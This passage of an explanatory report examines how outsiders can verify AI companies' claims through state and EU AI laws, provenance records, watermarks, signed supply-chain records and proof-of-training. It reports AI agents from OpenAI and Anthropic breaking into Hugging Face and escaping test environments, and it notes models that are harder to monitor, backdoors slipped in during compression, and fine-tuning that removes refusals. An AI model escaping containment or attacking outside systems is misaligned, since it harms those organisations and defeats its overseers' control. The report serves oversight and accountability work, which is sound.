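Both teams had the same documents, so secrecy can't explain the difference. DLA Piper reports that the agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency also relied on public complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached it. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 a day for a violation, but they have little reason to worry about the fine if nobody is likely to notice. The agency has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's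 recommendations.

The 17 are only potential violations, and DLA Piper's account doesn't describe them individually. But even if half were false alarms, the agency would have missed most of the real ones.

### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue of at least $500 million, as Fortune (2026) reported. They must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, and they may not make misleading statements about compliance. When they release a model, they must publish a transparency report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks, according to the law firm O'Melveny. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

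New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 (GLACIS's guide to state AI laws, 2026) but doesn't take effect until January 2027. The table compares the two laws. Its incident deadlines and New York's penalty come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Annual revenue of $500 million or more | Annual revenue over $500 million |
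| What they must publish | Safety framework, transparency reports | Safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Nobody can have broken the New York law yet, but the first public allegation under California's law came within six weeks of it taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework required special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear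 to have put those safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

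Even on OpenAI's reading, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it didn't, based on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Anyone can confirm online that OpenAI has published a framework. To find out whether the company followed it, an investigator would have to interpret an ambiguous sentence, measure an ability that has no agreed test, and learn which safeguards were running inside the company at the time of the release. California's Attorney General can investigate such questions, but the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was doing so. It has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and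 Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

SB 53 may also discourage companies from being precise. Each company writes its own framework and can be penalised for breaking it, so every specific promise adds legal risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as asking companies to adopt a plan of their choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. The vague frameworks that Stelling and colleagues criticised would be fairly easy to comply with. But before SB 53, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than embarrassment.

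The duty to report incidents also has gaps. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while still in internal testing, and the incident didn't trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. In August it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, so that developers would have to monitor them for attacks on other organisations' systems.

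### The European Commission's questions

European regulators have been trying to find out how many such incidents occurred. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Breaches can cost up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

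OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August, the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 companies, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

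On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

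The Commission has legal powers that the Brennan Center lacked, but it also began by asking the companies what they had done. Even an honest answer might be incomplete, since, according to Virkkunen, the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

In November, several policy organisations, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties in the Act depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in evaluations.

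The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, because the models had escaped from test environments. The Act has exemptions for research. But according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings to open in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies.

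## What can provenance records and watermarks prove about AI-generated content?

Part (f) of the example claim is that the model's outputs carry a mark identifying them as AI-generated. This is easier to check than the other parts because outsiders can ask the model for a picture, save the file and look for the mark.

AI companies mostly use two kinds of mark. A provenance record is a signed note inside the file about where the content came from. A watermark is a pattern in the picture, sound or text itself that software can detect but people don't notice. Social media platforms can look for either kind and show users a label.

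### How Content Credentials work

The main industry standard for provenance records is Content Credentials. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which oversees the standard, now has hundreds of members, including camera makers, news organisations and most of the large AI companies.

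Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street. Explainers from C2PA describe roughly these steps:

1. The generator writes some assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as when the generator made it and that the generator is an AI system.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and stores it with the assertions, which ties them to that exact picture.
3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a secret key.
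4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms who owns the key. The authority has to check that the owner is who they claim to be, C2PA notes.
5. When someone opens the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certification authority on a trust list.

The trust list is necessary because anyone can generate a key pair and sign a false statement that a picture came from a famous news agency. The hash would match and the signature would be valid, but the forger's certificate wouldn't lead back to an authority on the list. C2PA runs a programme that tests products against the standard, and developers whose products pass can get certificates covered by C2PA's own list.

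Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early if someone steals its key. C2PA therefore keeps a separate trust list of time-stamp authorities (C2PA, 2025), organisations that confirm when a signature existed. A program can later use the time-stamp to check that the certificate was valid at signing.

If a newspaper crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program signs a new credential for the cropped version and lists the original as an "ingredient". A collage of ten pictures would list ten ingredients, each with its own history, so the record can branch like a family tree.

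Readers can't check the whole tree themselves, though. The newspaper's file contains the cropped picture but usually not the original, so a reader has nothing to compare the original's hash with. When the editor adds the original, the editing program checks it and records the result, and readers have to trust that record.

The history can also have gaps. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, nothing records the crop. If an editor then opens and signs the cropped picture in one that supports it, C2PA treats the editor as vouching for the crop as well.

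### What a credential proves

A valid credential proves that the holder of a key signed a set of statements about a file, and that nobody has changed the file or the statements since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true. A camera could attach a valid credential to a photograph of a staged event.

Lying is less of a worry when an AI company signs a credential, because the company has little to gain from claiming a real photograph as its model's work. But the credential may still mislead people about how much the model did. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a file can carry Claude's mark when Claude only converted or summarised something a person had made.

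A credential could also include the version of the model that made the file. A verifier could then compare this with the version the company tested, which is part (a) of the example claim. However, the version number would still be the company's own statement, and the signature would only prevent others from altering it.

A missing credential doesn't show whether AI made a file. Many cameras and programs never add credentials, and files can easily lose them. Social media platforms, for example, often strip metadata from uploads automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. C2PA itself answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

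C2PA has a partial remedy for files that lose their credentials. A company can keep a copy of the credential online and either put a watermark in the picture or record a fingerprint of it, which a program can then use to find the copy. This works only as long as the watermark or fingerprint is still recognisable.

### How a text watermark works

Plain text has no place to store a credential. If someone copies a paragraph into an email, only the words carry over, so any mark has to be in the choice of words.

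*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method simple enough to work through by hand. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, a program uses the previous one to divide the model's vocabulary into marked and unmarked lists in a way that looks random. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a token from the marked list. Readers don't notice because the lists change with every token and several words would usually do equally well.

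A detector that has the rule can rebuild the lists for each position and count how many words came from the marked lists, without access to the model.

Suppose a text has 200 words, each a single token, and half the vocabulary is on the marked list for each word. A person who knows nothing about the lists would use about 100 marked words by chance. The detector finds 130. The standard deviation, or usual spread around 100, is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.07. The count is therefore 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2, standard deviations above 100. This is the text's *z* score. About one in 90,000 human texts would score this high.

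The same share of marked words is much weaker evidence in a short text. If 13 words in a 20-word text are marked, the share is still 65%, but *z* is only about 1.3, and roughly one in 11 human texts of that length would score at least that high.

In the researchers' own tests, watermarked passages of 200 tokens contained about 160 marked tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages at a threshold of *z* = 4. Most of the passages it missed were predictable ones with little choice of words, including some the model had more or less memorised.

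A false positive rate of one in 90,000 still produces many errors when a detector checks millions of texts. If a company ran this detector on ten million human-written texts, it would wrongly flag about 110 of them. If the company also checked 1,000 watermarked texts and the detector caught 980, about one in ten of all flagged texts would be human-written, so a flag would be a poor basis for accusing a student of cheating.

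The company could raise the threshold to 140 marked words, where it would expect fewer than one false alarm in ten million texts. But it would then miss more watermarked texts, particularly edited ones.

These figures also hold only if each word is like a separate coin toss, but real writing repeats itself. If "Obama" happens to be on the marked list after "Barack", an article that uses the full name 40 times gets 40 marked words from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting a repeated pair only once. Even so, measuring the false-alarm rate on a large collection of human writing is safer than relying on the formula.

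### Watermarks in use

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in 2026 with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a model often has several equally good next words and picks one at random. The watermark replaces the random pick with one that depends on a secret key and the few words before it. Someone with the key can check whether a text fits the resulting pattern.

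A watermark match shows that Claude was probably involved, but not that it was the author. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude chose every word, even though the ideas are someone else's. An essay that Claude only proofread may contain too few of its words for a detector to find the watermark. Code and factual passages also carry less of the watermark because they allow less choice of words.

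Failure to detect a watermark proves very little. The text may be too short, or it may come from another company's model, which would have its own key. Ordinary processing and deliberate editing can also weaken or remove any watermark in text, images or audio. Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act turned the marking of AI-generated content from a voluntary promise into a legal duty on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI systems must ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Organisations that use these systems must separately label deepfakes visibly. They must also label AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone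 takes editorial responsibility, as Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* explains.

Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

Article 50 requires the marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't specify how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, provides much of the detail. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has accepted it as a way to comply, and companies that choose another way have to convince regulators that it is good enough. According to the Commission, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and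 OpenAI, had signed the section for providers by 18 November.

The drafters concluded that one technique alone usually could not meet all four requirements, so the Code combines signed metadata (data stored in the file alongside the content) with a watermark.

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text inside a file such as a PDF | Required | Required, unless very short |
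| Plain text over 200 tokens | Not possible | Required |
| Very short plain text | Not possible | Not required |

The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA's fits the description.

Signatories must also provide a detector, generally for free. They can restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because results for plain text are less reliable. Anthropic restricts its text detector in this way and offers the public a free checker only for files. Anyone who uses a detector must be able to download a signed result that includes the time and a hash of the content. This gives a journalist, for instance, evidence of the result if the company later disputes it.

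The Code is weaker on performance. It requires companies to show low error rates but doesn't set a number, and companies can test their marks against their own benchmarks until regulators recognise common ones. The White House accord's minimum internal standards have the same problem, although under the Code regulators can at least review the tests.

The Code also does little about what happens after a file leaves the generator. Signatories that run social media platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata there. Someone who finds a suspicious picture may not know which company's detector to try. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

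### Do the generators add marks?

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 popular image generators before the duty applied. The researchers made at least two pictures with each, one from the neutral prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and watermarks and read the companies' documentation.

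Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) added a machine-readable mark, and some of those marked only some of their pictures. Among the companies that had built their own models, 8 out of 10 added marks. Many of the others were apps built on someone else's model, and a mark in the original model didn't always carry over. The researchers could detect a hidden watermark only if its developer had released a detector, so they may have missed some.

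Visible labels were rarer. The paper's summary gives 8% and its results section gives 18%, apparently because nine systems had visible labels, but users could remove the labels on five of them by changing a setting or paying.

### Do the platforms show labels?

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed it had a valid Content Credential, and posted it on eight social media platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, but the notice was in a description they had to click to see, and it didn't mention AI.

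The test used a single video, so it can't show how often each platform fails. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month, publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools.

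In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

Much of the failure came from platforms and generators using different formats. Google and OpenAI used different versions of the Content Credentials standard, while Meta used an older, simpler metadata tag. The table gives IPTC's results for three of the platforms.

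| Platform | Labelled Google's content | Labelled OpenAI's content | Labelled Meta's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Instagram | No | No | Some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised content from two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67%. This pattern also suggests the problem is fairly easy to fix. IPTC recommends that generators add both kinds of metadata, and its managing director told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they make it a priority.

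These results are far worse than the companies' scores for marking under the White House commitments. Companies earned credit there for describing a method, while Indicator tested whether a label appeared.

### Can the public detect the marks?

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with popular AI tools and found them for six. In 243 tests, only one of the six detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

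The other seven companies weren't necessarily breaking EU law, because existing systems had until December to comply. But a California law that took effect on the same day as Article 50 already required AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector, and Indicator chose companies that seemed to meet that threshold.

### Why a count of labels isn't enough

Companies can also cite how many labels they have applied, a total that was in the billions by March 2026, according to Indicator. That total doesn't include the AI-generated content that platforms missed. A platform that has labelled a billion AI-generated posts would have missed about 500 million others if it caught 67% of all such posts, or two billion if it caught a third.

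To work out its true labeling rate, a platform would need to know how much of its content is AI-generated, which is what the labels are supposed to show. Indicator avoided this problem by posting AI-generated content it had made, so it knew that every post should have been labeled. Its rates may not apply to everything on a platform, though, because people who want to deceive others can choose tools that add no marks. Platforms probably label a smaller share of that content than of Indicator's.

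### Visible and hidden marks

Outsiders could test these promises with few resources because the results were public. Indicator used some AI-generated images and a few accounts, and looked at each post. It didn't need a company's permission, records or secret key, so anyone who doubts its results can repeat the test.

Hidden watermarks are much harder to test without the company's help. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm from the outside that Claude's text had one by having the model write a number and then choose one of four fruits, thousands of times. A watermark changes the odds of each word based on the words just before it, so it should make different fruits more likely after different numbers.

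An existing version of the test detected no watermark in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. Desyatirikov showed on an open model why this might happen. Many watermarks switch off when a run of words repeats. If the program counts the user's prompt as part of the text, a number copied from the prompt is a repeat, so the watermark would be off in the part of the output that the test checks.

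A redesigned test found a clear effect on Fable and none on two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than others. This broke a rule that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the official result was inconclusive. An open model without a watermark also showed an effect of about the same size. Anthropic later added watermarks to the two comparison models, and one of them then showed an effect like Fable's, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation.

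After more than 13,000 responses in the main test alone, Desyatirikov had good reason to believe Anthropic but couldn't confirm the watermark. A researcher with access to Anthropic's detector could test it much more directly by submitting a mixture of Claude's writing and human writing and counting the detector's mistakes. Anthropic decides who gets that access, within the limits of the Code.

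## What can supply-chain records prove about where a model came from?

Parts (a), (b) and (c) of the example claim concern what data and code went into a model, which version the testers examined, and which version the company put on its servers. Software companies have kept records of such details for ordinary programs for years, and AI companies have begun to adapt these records for models.

### Records for ordinary software

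In 2019, hackers broke into SolarWinds, a US company that makes network management software. Early the next year they added malicious code to an update during the build, the step that turns source code into a program computers can run. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, and the signature was valid because the file did come from SolarWinds. Thousands of customers installed it.

A build record covers what happened before the signature. Many companies write these records in the in-toto format. Each record lists files with their hashes and makes a claim about them, for example that a certain build service made this program from that source code. The company then signs the list and the claim together, in a layered structure that *Sentry* (2025) describes.

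The value of a build record depends on who could have faked it. SLSA, a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sorts builds into levels. Level 1 requires only that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and level 3 also requires the service to prevent its users from tampering with the record or accessing the signing key.

Signing used to require programmers to guard a secret key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them log in with an ordinary account instead. It issues a certificate that links the account to a key for about ten minutes and records the signature in a public log.

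A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain that component. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in the technical documentation for products with digital elements, as ASD's ACSC, Australia's cybersecurity agency, notes.

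In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners updated their minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM). SBOM authors must now distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding (Smith, 2026, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*). The update also added a field for a digital signature. But the minimum contents don't cover everything needed to fully verify that an SBOM is accurate (Help Net Security, 2026, *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline*).

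The best way to check a build record is to repeat the build. If a second party builds the same source code and gets a file with the same hash, nobody added anything along the way. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, pass this test. Rebuilding the SolarWinds update on a clean machine would have produced a different file from the one the company signed.

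### Signing a model

In April 2025, engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released a tool for signing AI models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A model usually comes as a folder of files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The tool hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list.

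Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025) that the same list can cover datasets. They were still planning to add where the training data came from and what hardware the developer used. Without these additions, a signature shows who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, but not how the publisher made it.

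NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its online catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A signature helps only if someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checks by the organisations that download and run models remain manual. Red Hat, a software company, distributes a tool that can check a model's signature before the program serving the model starts, but only if the operator has labelled that program for checking.

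As with published hashes, only people who have the files can check a signature, so signing does little for users of closed models.

### Bills of materials for AI

An ordinary SBOM would list the programs around a model but not the data used to train it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should also include models and their data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for an AI SBOM, building on a shorter vision statement from June 2025. CISA's July update added no AI fields and referred readers to the G7 document.

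The G7 guidelines cover seven groups of information. The most useful items for a verifier are:

- the hash of the model's weights;
- the hash and origin of each dataset;
- the training techniques;
- the model's lineage, including any model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled to make it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, and distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Developers can record much of this in CycloneDX or SPDX, the two main SBOM formats, which both now have sections for AI.

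The guidelines are voluntary and leave a lot of room for incomplete answers. The company that made the model may not be the one writing the list, and whoever writes it should mark the model file's hash as unknown if they don't have access to the file. Many entries can be links to other documents. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, liked much of the guidance but said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* that many of the groups are "hard to measure" or even to define consistently across organisations.

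### A chain of records from data to deployment

These tools are most useful together. Suppose Company X trains a chatbot and keeps a signed record of each step. The hashes below are made up and shortened to four characters.

1. Before training, Company X hashes its dataset and gets 4b1e.
2. It hashes the training code and settings and gets 90c7.
3. After training, it hashes the weights and gets a83f. It signs a statement that running code 90c7 on dataset 4b1e produced weights a83f.
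4. An outside laboratory receives the weights, hashes them itself, and signs a report that a83f scored below a danger threshold on 1 March.
5. On 1 June, Company X's servers hash the weights they load and sign a record that they loaded a83f.

A verifier can follow the hashes from one record to the next. If Company X trains the model further in May to make it friendlier, the new weights will have a different hash, such as c5d2. The June record will then contain c5d2 while the laboratory's report contains a83f, so the verifier will know that the laboratory tested a different file.

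Each record exposes a particular kind of substitution, but a signer can also put something false in it.

| Record | Substitution it exposes | False statement that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | Someone edits the data after signing | "This is all the data we used" |
| Code and settings hash | Company X later produces different code for an inspector | "This is the code we ran" |
| Weights hash | Someone replaces the weights after training | "These weights came from that training run" |
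| Test report | Company X attaches the report to another version | "We reported every test, not just the best result" |
| Deployment record | Company X updates the model without a new test | "All our servers loaded this file" |

For example, Company X might train its model on the laboratory's test questions but leave them out of the dataset it hashes. 4b1e would then be the hash of an incomplete dataset. Every signature would be valid and every hash would match, but the model's test score would partly reflect memorization.

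*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring an AI agent to collect signed statements from several independent sources before it does something risky, such as deploying new software. The paper acknowledges the same limit, that any of these statements could be false.

The proposal still has two features that would strengthen Company X's chain. The first is a requirement for independent signatures, which make a false statement harder to arrange. Only the laboratory's report meets this requirement, because Company X signs everything else. The second is an expiry date on each statement. Company X's servers could refuse to load weights without a test report that names the same hash and is, say, less than 90 days old, which would help support the word "now" in the example claim.

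But Company X controls its servers, so it could run a second set that skips the check and keeps no records. Chips that attest to what they run could make this harder.

If the laboratory tested the model with a safety filter and Company X later switched the filter off, users would get different behaviour from the same weights. The test report and the deployment record should therefore include hashes of the filters and hidden instructions as well as the weights.

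### Compressed and fine-tuned copies

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for some home computers. The compressed model may behave almost the same as the original, but its hash is completely different and the developer's signature no longer covers it.

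Someone other than the developer often does the rounding. That person can sign the compressed file, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger, and still produce a valid signature. The signature would identify the converter without proving that the conversion was faithful.

A verifier could repeat the compression and compare hashes, as with Debian's packages. Liu and Tsai checked whether this was possible for the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no usable model file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the process, and only 19 named the version of the compression program. The original weights and other inputs were available for up to 148 of them, so the missing information was often just a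 few settings.

The researchers then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories. Using only the written descriptions, they matched one. They matched seven on an ordinary PC processor after supplying two missing details: how many bits the converter had used for each part of the model, and how the program rounded numbers. Some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation, and these tiny differences can change the final file.

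A single setting made the tested processors produce matching results for most types of compression, with almost no effect on the model's quality. Publishers could therefore fix much of this problem easily. However, the trial covered only one publisher's files, and an older file did not match under any setting the researchers tried.

A compressed model can be harmful even if a verifier repeats the conversion and gets an identical file. An attacker can design full-size weights that behave well until someone compresses them. An honest converter would then produce a harmful file, and the verifier would reproduce it. A tester has to test the compressed version to know how it behaves.

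Fine-tuning causes similar problems. It may change only a small share of the weights, but current tools have to hash and sign the whole model again, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). Small changes can also have large effects. For example, a short round of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The new record can list a83f as the model's ancestor, but the tests on a83f don't automatically apply to the fine-tuned model.

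### Repeating the training

If a verifier doubted Company X's statement that code 90c7 and dataset 4b1e produced weights a83f, running the training again would be very expensive for a frontier model and usually wouldn't reproduce the same file, even if the statement were true.

The reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. In the standard arithmetic that most programming languages use, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over millions of training steps. Developers can force a fixed order, but this can slow training, and it becomes harder when the verifier has different chips.

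Researchers have therefore worked on ways to check a training run without repeating all of it, known as proof-of-training or proof-of-learning. Most schemes work roughly like this:

1. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, called a checkpoint, and notes which data it used between checkpoints.
2. It commits to these records by publishing their hashes, so that it can't change them later.
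3. The verifier picks some stretches of training at random and reruns each one from its starting checkpoint.
4. If the results are close enough to the developer's next checkpoint, the stretch passes.

In experiments, mostly on small models, accurate training records passed the checks, which required much less compute than the original training. Some schemes also test whether each checkpoint fits the most recent training data better than other data, which is evidence that the developer trained on that data.

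The main weakness is that a verifier has to allow for honest rounding differences. Other researchers have used that allowance to build fake training records that passed, with less computation than real training takes. Later schemes closed some of these gaps by controlling the rounding more strictly, but no method is yet widely accepted for a frontier training run.

Random checks can also miss small amounts of cheating. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier reruns 100. If the developer faked ten stretches, the verifier has about a 65% chance of picking at least one. If it faked only one, perhaps to hide a small amount of extra data, the chance falls to 10%. Liu and Tsai give the general rule that the number of spot checks needed grows in proportion to the total divided by the number of fakes.

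The verifier also needs the training data, the checkpoints and suitable chips, so the developer would have to share its most valuable secrets or provide a secure place for the checks. A training record covers only the run the developer declared. It can't show whether the developer trained the model further or trained another one in secret.

### Documenting training data

Training data is even harder to check if the developer doesn't know exactly what is in it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where AI datasets come from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the licences were missing and more than half of those listed were wrong. A company that copied this licence information into its bill of materials could unknowingly sign a false statement.

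The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. The European Commission released a template for it in July 2025. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and give more general information about licensed data, users' data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. They also have to list the websites they scraped most heavily, normally the top 10% by amount of content. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

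The summary will help publishers and other website owners find out whether a developer used their work. The owner of a large news site that appears on the list will know that the developer used it, but a small blog that isn't listed could still have been used, because a developer that scraped ten million sites could leave nine million of them out.

It is much less useful for checking part (c). The template doesn't include hashes, so a verifier can't match the summary to particular files or confirm that it describes the data used to train a particular set of weights. The summary also doesn't give enough detail to show whether the test questions were in the training data. A signed dataset hash would identify the files, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* notes that developers still lack an efficient way to tie signed statements about training data to the models trained on it.

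### Distillation

A model can also be derived from another model without any trace of it in its files. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the answers. The student's weights are new and needn't resemble the teacher's. Every hash and signature in the student's records can be correct even if the dataset consists largely of another company's outputs. Distillation is common and not illegal, but leading US developers restrict it in their terms of use.

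In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly hid their locations by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations".

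The agencies suggest that US companies look for distillation in their account and traffic records. The warning signs reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) include accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. These records are fairly good evidence that someone collected a lot of answers, but they can't show on their own what the customer did with the answers, since the training happened on the customer's computers.

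The dates in at least one part of the accusation are inconsistent. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have given the wrong period, or may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy doesn't refute the broader accusation, but outsiders can't resolve it without the underlying records.

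An honest bill of materials would show whether a model was distilled from another, because the G7 guidelines ask developers to include the models they used for distillation. But a company that distilled a rival's model in breach of its terms of use would have an obvious reason to leave that entry blank, and a verifier who saw only the blank entry couldn't tell that anything was missing.

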